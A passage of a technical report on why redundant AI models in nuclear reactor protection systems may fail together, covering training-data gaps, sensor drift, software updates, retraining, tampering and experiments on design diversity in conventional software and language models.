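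Scarce data can handicap AI models even without an accident. In *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), a benchmark for reactor models, standard deep-learning models struggled when they had little data and had to predict quantities at many points in space. Component failures add to the problem by producing unusual readings. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that AI is more likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs that its training data represent poorly, and gives failures of connected components as an example.

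A network's everyday accuracy is therefore weak evidence of its reliability in a safety system. In the beta-factor model, p covers only the times when the plant needs the channel, and these mostly come in unusual conditions. A network could be right for 99.99% of the seconds in a year and still fail in every loss of flow.

### Four causes of a shared error

Missing data is only one way for all the copies to produce the same wrong estimate. Separating the possible causes is useful because a check that detects one may miss another.

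When conditions are missing from the training data, as in the loss of flow above, the readings are correct but unfamiliar. An engineer or a program could in principle notice this by comparing the readings with the training data.

When the simulator that generated the data is biased, as in the earlier example of one that exaggerates cooling at low flow, the readings may look entirely familiar. Exposing the bias requires data from another source. Jeong and colleagues had no other accident code and no plant data to check their model against, and they note that it imitates the simulator's outputs, which may differ from what instruments would show in a badly damaged core. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes core-monitoring work that tried to correct such differences by aligning simulated data with real operating data. This is harder for accidents because there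 is so little real data.

When a sensor drifts or fails, the model may respond correctly to a wrong reading. If each division has its own flow meter and only one drifts, the other three divisions can still trip the reactor. The vote doesn't protect against the error if one meter supplies all four copies, or if a technician miscalibrates all four meters in the same way. Conventional trip logic has this weakness too, but Adelard considers AI systems more susceptible to gradual changes in their inputs, including those caused by sensor degradation. A failed sensor can also create unfamiliar conditions. If a shared flow meter sticks at 100% while the coolant heats up, the model receives a combination of readings that no working plant would produce.

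Finally, a model can be wrong on an input well inside its training data range. The output of a conventional formula usually changes predictably between two test points. Adelard warns that an AI model's output often does not, so the model may be wrong on inputs that lie between ones the developers tested successfully. Ruling out such errors would require testing every possible input, which is rarely feasible. In the example plant, the network might be right at 84% and 86% flow but 200°C too low at 85%.

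Adelard's scheme divides AI failures into causes, pathologies and symptoms. Causes are problems in the algorithm, data or software that developers failed to prevent or detect. Pathologies are the unwanted behaviours that result, such as data drift, confirmation bias and hallucination (plausible but false output from a generative model). They vary with the type of AI, so a classifier does not hallucinate but may be systematically biased because it learned to rely on the wrong features. For a temperature network, the likely problems are data drift and systematic bias. Adelard expects the list of pathologies to grow as more organisations use AI and recommends research to extend it.

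Some pathologies have no symptoms that an observer could distinguish from normal behaviour. Adelard's example is an output that is wrong but highly plausible. In a redundant system, disagreement between channels often exposes a faulty one, but identical copies that make the same error don't disagree.

Adelard also argues that AI failures are systematic in principle, but that engineers may in practice have to treat them as random because nobody can list the inputs that cause them. This is reasonable for a single component, but it would be a serious mistake to treat the failures of four copies as independent, since the same inputs cause all four to fail.

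### The EBR-II study

Shorthill and colleagues tested several of these effects on the digital twin of EBR-II, the experimental sodium-cooled reactor. They used the GOTHIC simulator, which engineers had compared with experiments at the real reactor. In each simulated accident, one of the two coolant pumps slowed down over 20 to 80 seconds while the other sped up to compensate.

The twin is a small neural network that estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel. It uses the total coolant flow through the core and the temperature in the upper plenum, the space above the core where hot sodium collects. These two readings were chosen from fourteen because they correlated most strongly with fuel temperature. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10°C of the simulated temperature.

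The researchers trained the twin on 125 transients, in which the fuel was between 606°C and 698°C. They then tested it on three sets of 255 new transients. One set resembled the training data, one included hotter fuel and one stayed colder. Each transient lasted 200 seconds and produced 2,000 estimates, so each set had 510,000 estimates.

#### The reliability score

The study's main purpose was to test a reliability score called DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation), which measures how close an estimate is to the training data. For each new estimate, it finds the nearest training points, three in this study, and compares the flow, the plenum temperature and the fuel temperature. Its default formula for the match with one training point can be written as

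K = 0.2^(2d), where d = √[(Δ₁/ℓ₁)² + (Δ₂/ℓ₂)² + (Δ₃/ℓ₃)²]

Each Δ is the difference in one of the three quantities. Each ℓ is a length the developers choose to set how far from a training point they will trust the model. The score is the average K over the nearest points, multiplied by the model's success rate on its training data. The researchers set this success rate to 1 to study the effect of distance alone.

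In the researchers' main settings, ℓ was 20 kg per second for flow and 20°C for both temperatures. An estimate scores 1 if it coincides with three training points, and 0.2 if it differs from them by 10°C in one temperature and in nothing else. The researchers accepted estimates that scored at least 0.5, which by this formula allows a difference of at most about 4.3°C when only one temperature differs.

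The score can detect some errors on familiar inputs because the comparison includes the estimate itself. For example, a flow of 350 kg per second with a plenum temperature of 520°C was well represented in the training data. But if the twin had estimated a fuel temperature of 690°C under those conditions, the score would have been zero, because no nearby training point had fuel that hot.

#### Results

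The percentages below follow from the study's counts:

| Test set | Fuel temperature | Estimates within 10°C | Estimates accepted by DARE | Wrong estimates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 606–698°C | 84.3% | 75.2% | 0 |
| Hotter | 606–728°C | 78.7% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Colder | 605–630°C | 76.2% | 41.2% | 0 |

Some of the published numbers conflict. For the hotter set, one count has 108,590 wrong estimates and another has none. The table uses 108,590, which agrees with the researchers' accuracy score for the unfiltered twin. They also give the unfiltered twin a perfect score on the colder set, despite counting 121,195 wrong estimates there.

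The twin was wrong about one time in six even on familiar transients, and hotter conditions lowered its success rate by less than six percentage points. It did worst on the colder set, although flow and both temperatures stayed almost entirely within their training ranges. Checking that each reading is within its range is therefore not enough, because the combination of readings may still be rare in the training data. The error rates are weak evidence of what a carefully built model could achieve, because the researchers were testing the score and did not claim that the twin was accurate.

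The score's main task was to reject wrong estimates, and it accepted none in any of the three sets. But it also rejected 11% of the correct estimates in the similar set, 46% in the colder set, and either 60% or 68% in the hotter set, depending on which count is right. In one hotter transient it rejected 92%, and accepted estimates only from the first 25 seconds.

If the example plant used such a score, all four divisions would probably reject their estimates at about the same time, because they would compare nearly the same readings with the same training data. The plant would then lose the function just as the transient became serious. This is still better than four confident wrong estimates, because a visible loss lets the plant switch to a fallback. The researchers suggest one that does not depend on learned data.

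#### Sensor drift

In two further tests, one at steady power and one during a loss of flow, the researchers gave the plenum temperature reading an error that grew by 0.1°C per second. The twin's estimates rose along with the faulty reading. In the loss-of-flow test, 1,310 of 2,001 estimates were wrong by more than 10°C. The score rejected all of these, but it also rejected 376 of the 691 correct ones.

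An upward drift like this would tend to cause a needless trip in a protection system. A downward drift would be more dangerous because it could hide real overheating, but the researchers did not report testing one. They also assumed that only one input drifts at a time. A drift of 0.1°C per second, or 360°C per hour, is far faster than drift from ordinary ageing. With slower drift, a wrong reading could stay close to training points from a different but genuine plant condition for a long time, and a wrong estimate might then get an acceptable score.

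#### What the score missed

The score's perfect record depended on the lengths chosen for the two inputs. When the researchers optimised these lengths on the training data, they got 26.8 kg per second and 22.8°C, only slightly more than before, but the score then accepted about 500 wrong estimates in the similar set.

The score also cannot detect simulator bias. GOTHIC supplied both the training data and the temperatures used as the true values, so a bias in GOTHIC would not have shown up as an error. An estimate that reproduces a biased simulation closely matches the training data and receives a nearly perfect score.

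The method's developers acknowledge that it applies only to models whose output depends on current readings, not earlier ones. They also acknowledge that it would needlessly restrict a model that had learned the underlying physics well enough to be accurate in conditions its training data didn't cover.

Most importantly for common-cause failure, the study tested one model, not a set of redundant copies. It measured how often that model went wrong and how well a score detected its errors. The claim that copies would have gone wrong together is an inference, though a fairly safe one for a deterministic network whose copies receive nearly the same readings.

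### Other reactor models in 2026

The EBR-II results come entirely from a simulator. In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) used measurements from a laboratory test loop with the main components of a pressurised water reactor. They compared seven kinds of model on records of normal operation, a power reduction and a station blackout, and chose the most accurate. They then ran it, without updating it, on two transients unlike those records. In one, a heat pipe in the upper part of the reactor vessel provided a new path for heat to leave. The other followed a power and flow schedule that was not in the records.

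The frozen model's average error was 7.06 on the new transients, compared with 2.91 on its training records. These numbers average the errors in 77 temperatures, pressures and flows, each in its own unit, so only their ratio, about 2.4, means much. Part of the increase would probably have appeared on any new data, since a model usually does best on the records it learned from. But in the heat-pipe test, the predictions drifted away from several measured temperatures and flows, like the error in the example plant's loss of flow. An operator would find such a drift harder to notice than a sudden jump.

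Jeong and colleagues tested their accident model on 1,100 simulated scenarios held out of training. These were all versions of the accident it was trained on, so the results show how performance varies among those versions, not how the model handles a new kind of accident. In a typical scenario the model followed the simulator closely over 72 hours, but in 3.2% of scenarios it did worse than simply predicting each quantity's average throughout.

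Failures were more common in scenarios far from the training data, so Jeong and colleagues built a screen that sends a scenario back to the full simulator if its predictions stray too far from that data. The screen accepted about 37% of the scenarios in a separate evaluation group, and none of those was among the failures. But across four separately trained versions of the model, an average of 8.8% of the accepted scenarios broke at least one of the study's accuracy checks on the temperature of coolant leaving the core. Without the screen, 21.3% of scenarios did so in the main version. The distance measure ranked these temperature errors only slightly better than chance.

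Jeong and colleagues' screen caught the gross failures but missed many errors in a quantity that matters for safety. This partial success supports Adelard's advice not to rely heavily on monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs. Developers have to build such monitors from the same training data as the model, so a gap or bias in the data can affect both.

The errors were also often in the dangerous direction. For quantities that were rising as the accident worsened, the model's predictions were too low at most time steps. A protection system with this tendency would be more likely to miss a needed trip than to trip unnecessarily. Jeong and colleagues consider the model suitable for screening accident scenarios offline, but not for advising operators in real time or establishing safety margins.

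### When sensor differences break the agreement

Whether small differences between the channels' readings stop the copies from failing together depends mostly on how sharply the estimate changes with the reading:

difference between estimates ≈ slope × difference between readings

In the example plant's loss of flow, the estimate rises by about 4°C for each 1% fall in flow while flow is between 80% and 60%. Between 45% and 35%, it rises by only 0.2°C for each 1%. In this lower range, two flow meters that differ by 1% would produce estimates 0.2°C apart, even though both estimates are more than 80°C too low. That difference is too small to trigger the trip or alert anyone.

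Developers try to make models insensitive to small differences because real sensors are noisy. In a 2020 dissertation, *Development of the Machine Learning-based Safety Significant Factor Inference Model*, Lee trained another network to infer fuel temperature in a simulated EBR-II. Its estimates stayed within 1% of the simulated value despite 5% random noise in the measurements. The network also worked on some transients outside its training range but did poorly far from that range. If 5% noise barely changes the estimate, a 1% difference between channels' measurements won't change it much either. Copies would therefore plausibly agree closely, although noise resistance in familiar conditions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

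Differences between the readings matter more at the edge of a region where the copies are wrong, but a fast transient crosses that edge quickly. If flow is falling by 1.5% per second and the readings span 1%, they fall on both sides of the edge for less than a second.

They matter most when the bad region is narrower than the spread of the readings. Suppose the readings scatter evenly and independently over 1% of flow, and the network has a pocket of error only 0.1% wide somewhere within that spread. Each copy then has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong at a given moment. If the pocket makes the estimate too low, the trip fails only when at least three copies are in it:

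4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.004

That is about four in 1,000, so redundancy still gives useful protection. If the pocket makes the estimate too high, two wrong copies are enough to cause a spurious trip, and the chance of having at least two is about 5%. A pocket 10% of flow wide would usually make all four copies wrong.

These calculations assume a network that uses only current readings. A model that feeds its own predictions back as inputs, like Jeong and colleagues' model, might turn small initial differences into large ones. In their tests, the average error grew from 0.16% of each quantity's range at the first step to 8.3% at the last. They did not test whether copies that started from slightly different readings would drift apart or all drift the same way.

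Engineers might also remove the differences themselves by averaging the four flow readings to reduce noise and sending the average to every division. Each copy would then receive the same number, so even a pocket 0.1% wide would affect either all four copies or none.

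## How updates, retraining and tampering reach every copy

Over decades of operation, the example plant's network would need changes, for example to correct its error at low flow or to suit a new fuel design. The supplier would make and test each change once, then package it as a release containing the weights, the runtime and the settings used to prepare the readings. A technician would then load the same release into all four divisions, and any other plant that uses the network would also install it.

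If a technician installs a faulty file in all four divisions, they will share its errors despite having separate rooms and power supplies. The usual installation check does not catch these errors. It compares a checksum (a short number calculated from the file's contents) with the supplier's value, and a match shows only that the file arrived undamaged, with any errors the supplier's version contained.

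### The CrowdStrike update

A conventional software incident outside nuclear power shows how far one file can spread. The security company CrowdStrike makes software that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. It released a new configuration file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file sent more than 8 million Windows systems into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

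CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a miscount. Since February, one part of the program had supplied 20 values for comparison with the rules in these files, although its definition called for 21. This did no harm for five months because every rule, in testing and in use, accepted anything in the 21st place, and the program never had to read a value there. One rule in the July file required a particular 21st value, so the program tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

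This was a latent defect, and the update delivered its trigger to every copy. CrowdStrike checked the file before release, but the checking program was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so it could not detect that one was missing.

CrowdStrike's software includes AI models, but the company says files of this kind are separate from them, and the failure involved no reactor safety system. The crashes were also obvious, whereas a wrong fuel temperature could reach all four divisions of the example plant in the same way while every computer kept running normally.

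### Changes to weights, software and settings

A new set of weights can change the network's output for any input, including inputs it used to get right. The supplier can also send the wrong set. Suppose it makes networks for two fuel designs and sends the example plant the wrong one, which reads 90°C too low for this plant's fuel. The checksum matches because the file is genuine. Power control therefore holds the fuel at 1,290°C instead of 1,200°C, and a trip set for 1,400°C would not occur until 1,490°C. Engineers could catch this by running the plant's own recorded readings through the old and new versions and comparing the estimates. The supplier's standard test might miss it if the test data came from the other fuel.

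A new runtime or compiler (the program that turns source code into processor instructions) leaves the weights unchanged but can change how the computer does the arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. This would usually shift the estimate by a tiny fraction of a degree.

Unusual values are more dangerous. Suppose the flux reading goes off the top of its scale during a fast rise in power. The old runtime treated such a reading as the highest value on the scale, but the new one returns a code that means "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, the comparison "greater than 1,400" is false for that code, so no division votes for a trip. To catch this, engineers would have to run the old and new software on the plant's own type of processor, include extreme and invalid readings in the inputs, and compare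 the outputs one by one. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list hardware differences among the reasons a model may perform differently in service than in testing.

Input scaling converts a sensor's signal into the number that the network takes as input. Suppose the supplier corrects the network's error at low flow, but the release has a mistake at the lower end of its scaling table. Full flow still reads as 100%, but 60% reads as 70%, and 33% reads as 50%. In the earlier loss of flow, the reactor should trip when flow reaches 50%. If the estimate depends on flow alone, the trip now comes about 15 seconds later, with the fuel above 1,500°C. A check at full power would miss the mistake, but technicians would catch it by feeding in known signals at several points across the range.

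Installing correct settings can also disrupt a plant. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a case involving conventional software at Browns Ferry Unit 2 in May 1996. When new parameters in the feedwater control software took effect, part of the software restarted and set the demanded pump speed to zero for a few seconds. The water level fell and the reactor tripped from full power. Plant staff had not known that saving new parameters would do this.

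### The Hatch shutdown

An update can also affect a reactor when it is installed on a computer that has no part in controlling it. The usual example is the Hatch plant in Georgia, where Unit 2 shut down on 7 March 2008 and stayed down for 48 hours. An engineer had installed a software update on a computer on the plant's business network (Krebs, 2008, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, Washington Post).

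*Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant*, by Garabito, quotes a longer passage from the Post that describes the supposed mechanism. The computer monitored data from one of the main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system, and the safety systems misread the missing data as a fall in cooling water. The Post attributed this account to a report filed with the NRC.

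The notice from that day in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) does not fit this account well, because it describes a real fall in water level. The reactor lost its feedwater and tripped, and the level dropped to about 90 inches (2.3 metres) above the top of the fuel. Two backup cooling systems started automatically and restored the level, although operators had to control one of them by hand when its flow oscillated. The notice does not mention software, and the cause was still under investigation. The two accounts would agree if the reset had stopped the feedwater, but this is a guess.

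Hatch is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The shutdown is well documented, but this report relies on press reports for its link to the update. No AI model was involved, and the safety systems worked. If the press reports are right, the case shows that a change can spread through a data connection that nobody regards as part of the safety design. A plant that fed its fuel-temperature networks from a shared data server would have such a connection to all four divisions.

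### Drift and retraining

Even if nobody touches the network, the plant around it changes. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish two effects, both separate from the sensor drift discussed earlier:

- Data drift means that the original training data no longer represent the readings in service. This could happen if the example plant began to reduce power every night to follow demand.
- Model drift means that the model no longer represents the physical process faithfully. Fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, for example, so the same readings can come to mean a higher fuel temperature.

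Comparing new readings with the training data can reveal data drift but can miss model drift, because the readings may look the same as before. Either kind of drift would affect all four copies at about the same time, since they all monitor the same reactor.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the network on recent data, and the regulators accept that this may be necessary. They warn that it can introduce new biases or lead to overfitting, in which a model fits its latest data so closely that it does worse on anything else. They offer no measured example from a nuclear plant, but a simple calculation shows how the damage could go unnoticed. Suppose the developers judge the retrained network by its average squared error over all their test data:

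| Plant condition | Share of test data | Typical error before | Typical error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near full power | 99% | 20°C | 5°C |
| Low flow | 1% | 10°C | 100°C |

Before: 0.99 × 20² + 0.01 × 10² = 397

After: 0.99 × 5² + 0.01 × 100² ≈ 125

The score improves by more than two-thirds even though the error at low flow is now ten times as large. If the network now reads too low in that condition, the reactor will trip at 1,500°C instead of 1,400°C. A test with a separate limit for each plant condition would reject the new version, provided the developers had included low flow. Test data taken only from recent operation would probably not include low flow.

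Recent readings also lack measured fuel temperatures, so the developers must pair them with temperatures from a physics calculation. Any error in that calculation carries into the new weights and then into every division.

### What an approval covers

An approval applies to one combination of model weights, runtime, settings and processor. Changing any of them can change the model's estimate, so version control has to record all four under one version number. If the plant's records list only the weights file, two divisions could appear to match but produce different estimates.

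With conventional software, engineers can usually see which lines have changed and work out what depends on them. Retraining may slightly alter every weight, leaving no unchanged part of the network to which the old results still apply. Engineers should rerun the old tests, but ten years of good service from version 1 is weak evidence of how version 2 will behave in a rare accident.

The CrowdStrike case shows a similar gap in conventional software. The company puts each new release of its Windows program through Microsoft's certification tests, using the latest configuration files. The July file came after those tests and changed what the certified program did without changing its code.

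Suppose the copy in each of four divisions keeps learning from its own readings and updates itself once a week. After a year the plant would have run 208 new versions, and its engineers would have tested only the original. The copies would no longer be identical, but they might well keep the original's errors, because they all started from it and learned from nearly the same readings. Disagreements between divisions would also become harder to interpret. If one division read 30°C higher than the others, the technicians would not know whether its sensor had failed or its network had learned something different.

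Permanently freezing the model would avoid the risks of changing it, but would leave known errors in place and let drift accumulate.

### Deliberate changes

An attacker could also plant a fault deliberately by compromising the supplier or corrupting the training data, and ordinary distribution would then carry it to every copy. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that many AI systems contain data, software and hardware from outside or open sources, and that malicious activity can alter a model's behaviour in new ways, including through its training data. They expect AI to give attackers even more openings than conventional software does, but their paper does not cover the resulting risk to nuclear facilities.

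Tampering weakens two of the arguments that engineers use for accidental faults. The first is that a defect with a rare trigger will seldom matter, but an attacker may have chosen the trigger, so past frequencies are a poor guide. The second is that a release from a trusted supplier is safe to install. A digital signature can confirm who issued a file, but if the supplier has been compromised, the signature will be valid even though the file contains the fault.

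### Installing in one division first

Staged installation limits how far a bad release spreads before anyone notices. CrowdStrike adopted it after July 2024 and now sends new files to a small group of machines, then to larger groups, pausing at each step to look for problems. In the example plant, one division would install the new version while the other three kept the old one, and engineers would compare the estimates.

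Two-out-of-four voting works well for this at first. The table is based on the assumptions that the old version is right, that the new version is wrong in some event, and that each remaining old channel fails independently of the others, once in 1,000 demands.

| Divisions with the new version | Chance of no trip if the new version reads too low | Spurious trip if the new version reads too high |
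|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a million | No |
| 2 | 2 in 1,000 | Yes |
| 3 or 4 | Certain | Yes |

The long trial should take place in the first stage, when only one division has changed, because that stage provides most of the protection. Once two divisions have changed, both remaining old channels must work to trip the reactor, and once three have changed, the one remaining old channel cannot trip it alone.

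The trial can reveal only faults that appear while it is running. CrowdStrike's July file crashed machines the next time Windows sent a particular kind of notification, so a small first group would very probably have exposed it. The original miscount, however, had already gone undetected through several successful releases. If a fault in the example plant's new version appears only in a condition that occurs about once in ten years, a one-month trial has less than a 1% chance of encountering it, and a one-year trial has about a 10% chance. Engineers can supplement the trial with simulated transients, but only for conditions they think of.

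Running two versions makes a failing sensor slower to detect. Their estimates will differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so an alarm for disagreement between divisions has to allow a wider gap. Technicians must also keep track of two sets of files and settings, and could install the wrong one.

Staging also delays corrections. If the new version fixes a defect that would make all the old copies miss a trip, the plant remains exposed to that defect until engineers update a second division, because one corrected division cannot trip the reactor alone. If the first trial lasts a year, the plant relies on a version its engineers know is faulty for that whole year.

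## Whether different AI models fail independently

Copies of one network make the same errors, so the natural remedy is to use different networks. The example plant could buy one fuel-temperature network for divisions 1 and 2 and another, from a separate supplier, for divisions 3 and 4. If each network fails on one demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand only once in a million demands. Software engineers once hoped for the same benefit from separately written programs, and most of what is known about this remedy comes from their tests.

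### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether programs written independently fail independently. The case for N-version programming rested on the assumption that they do. In this method, separate teams write several programs to one specification, and the system acts on the majority result. Engineers had already proposed a two-program version for reactor shutdown.

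Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the task with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

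Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Each input stood for an unusual event, so if such events came every ten minutes, the test would represent about twenty years of use.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed:

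| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs, a tenth of the number observed. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

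About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some of these shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Similar teaching does not seem to explain the shared faults, because those in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

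Using several programs still improved reliability. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, reports that a majority vote among three of the programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios did worse than some single programs. Knight and Leveson gave average failure rates of 7 in 10,000 for one program and 4 in 100,000 for a majority vote among three, an improvement by a factor of about 18. If three programs of average quality had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1.5 inputs in a million, making it nearly 500 times as reliable as one program.

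The experiment used students, one task and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. Professional programs can share errors too, as did the four mathematical programs that Shorthill and colleagues cite. But that anecdote doesn't show how often the four were wrong separately.

### The dispute over the result

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

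Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They point out that their programs failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. They also argue that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Finally, the specification for the six-language experiment was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

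The reply gives one side's account of the dispute, but another group's matching result strongly supports it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. The group, which included Kelly, one of the critics, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently.

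The effect seems to have been much smaller in the NASA study. According to the reply, the NASA programs failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 0.02%, compared with about 0.01% if failures were independent. These figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that three-program systems failed about twice as often as independence predicts, compared with nearly thirty times as often in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The programs did not fail independently in either study, but neither study gives a correction factor that an engineer could apply to a new system.

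One of the objections matters more for reactors than it did for missiles. Joseph argued that a vote produces a wrong result only when the programs make similar errors at the same time, since three different wrong answers have no majority. This gives a trip system little protection because each division can only vote to trip or not. If the fuel is at 1,500°C and two networks estimate 1,200°C and 1,350°C, their estimates differ by 150°C, but both vote against a trip at 1,400°C.

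### Why separately developed versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give an explanation that needs no communication between the teams and no shared code. Some demands are simply harder than others. Let t be the difficulty of a demand, meaning the chance that a randomly developed version fails on it. If two teams work independently, both versions fail on that particular demand with probability t². Averaging over all demands gives

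chance that both fail = (mean of t)² + variance of t

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. Independent development therefore produces independent failures only in that unlikely case.

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of demands have t = 0.1 and the rest have t = 0.0001. The mean is

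(0.01 × 0.1) + (0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.001099

so each version fails about once in 900 demands. Independence predicts that both fail with probability

0.001099² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

or 1.2 in a million. The model gives

(0.01 × 0.1²) + (0.99 × 0.0001²) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

or 1 in 10,000, which is about 83 times more.

When one version fails, the demand is probably hard, because about 91% of all failures come from the hard 1% of demands. The other version then fails with probability 0.09, rather than the 0.001 that independence would predict. In the beta-factor model, this means about 9% of each version's failures are shared. Two identical copies would share all their failures and fail together on 1.1 demands in 1,000, so using two different versions still makes joint failure eleven times less likely.

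In Eckhardt and Lee's example, the average failure probability is 2 in 10,000, and no input would make more than 10% of versions fail. Bringing the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen because inputs vary in difficulty.

More versions can even make a vote worse. When more than half of all possible versions would fail on an input, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. Eckhardt and Lee thought this perhaps highly unlikely for conventional programs. It seems more likely for networks, because an accident that is missing from everyone's training data could defeat nearly all of them. Suppose t = 0.9 for such an accident and the example plant has four separately developed networks, one in each division. The trip fails if at least three are wrong:

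(4 × 0.9³ × 0.1) + 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.95

A single network would fail with probability 0.90. Four different networks would fail slightly more often, because a trip needs two of them to be right.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the argument beyond software to redundant components in general, whose chance of failing varies with the conditions in which they operate. Any such variation makes the system less reliable than independence predicts, unless the designers have deliberately made the components different.

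### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws on the same pool of possible versions, so the same demands are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller drop this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They let the two versions come from different methods, A and B, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty for each demand:

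chance that both fail = (mean of t for A) × (mean of t for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the demands that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, both methods fail on the same demand less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier example shows how much depends on the overlap. Suppose each method has t = 0.1 for its own hard 1% of demands and t = 0.0001 for the rest:

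| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| Half | 50 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 1.2 |
| None | 0.2 |

The 1% row corresponds to independence, because 1% is the overlap that would occur by chance. Removing half the overlap only halves the joint failures. Joint failures fall to the level expected under independence only if the two methods have almost no weaknesses in common.

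Negative covariance is possible, but it would be unwise to count on it. According to a review by Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a negative one only in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the latter rather contrived. Measuring the correlation took dozens of versions, and a real project will never have that many. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, experiments cannot show that versions fail independently.

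If either of two equally reliable versions can shut the reactor down, deliberately using different methods should do better on average than leaving the differences to chance. A second method that is much less reliable can cancel this gain. Littlewood and colleagues also describe cases in which different methods make a two-out-of-three voting system worse.

Diversity can also increase spurious trips. In the example plant, each of the two networks controls two votes, so either can trip the reactor by itself if it reads too high. Network error causes a missed trip only if both read too low. Compared with a plant using four copies of one network, this plant would miss fewer necessary trips but have up to twice as many spurious trips from network errors.

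### Errors that language models share

The largest measurements of shared errors in machine-learning models concern large language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the paper measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

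| Collection | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models in the first collection and 97.5% of those in the second agreed more often than chance would predict. Some of this agreement has a known cause. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors, and one appears to have been built from the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A buyer who picked those two for their different suppliers would have gained almost no diversity in their errors.

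Using different suppliers and architectures (the internal layouts of the networks) removed only part of the agreement between models. In the Hugging Face collection, a statistical fit gives about 40% agreement for two models of average accuracy that share neither supplier nor architecture, far above the 13% expected from random choice. Sharing a supplier adds about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture about 8, for a total of roughly 54%. On Helm, sharing a supplier adds only about 2 points to a base of 60%.

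More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Kim and colleagues say that study's measure adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. The adjustment for accuracy makes the study a useful check, because two accurate models will often agree simply by being right.

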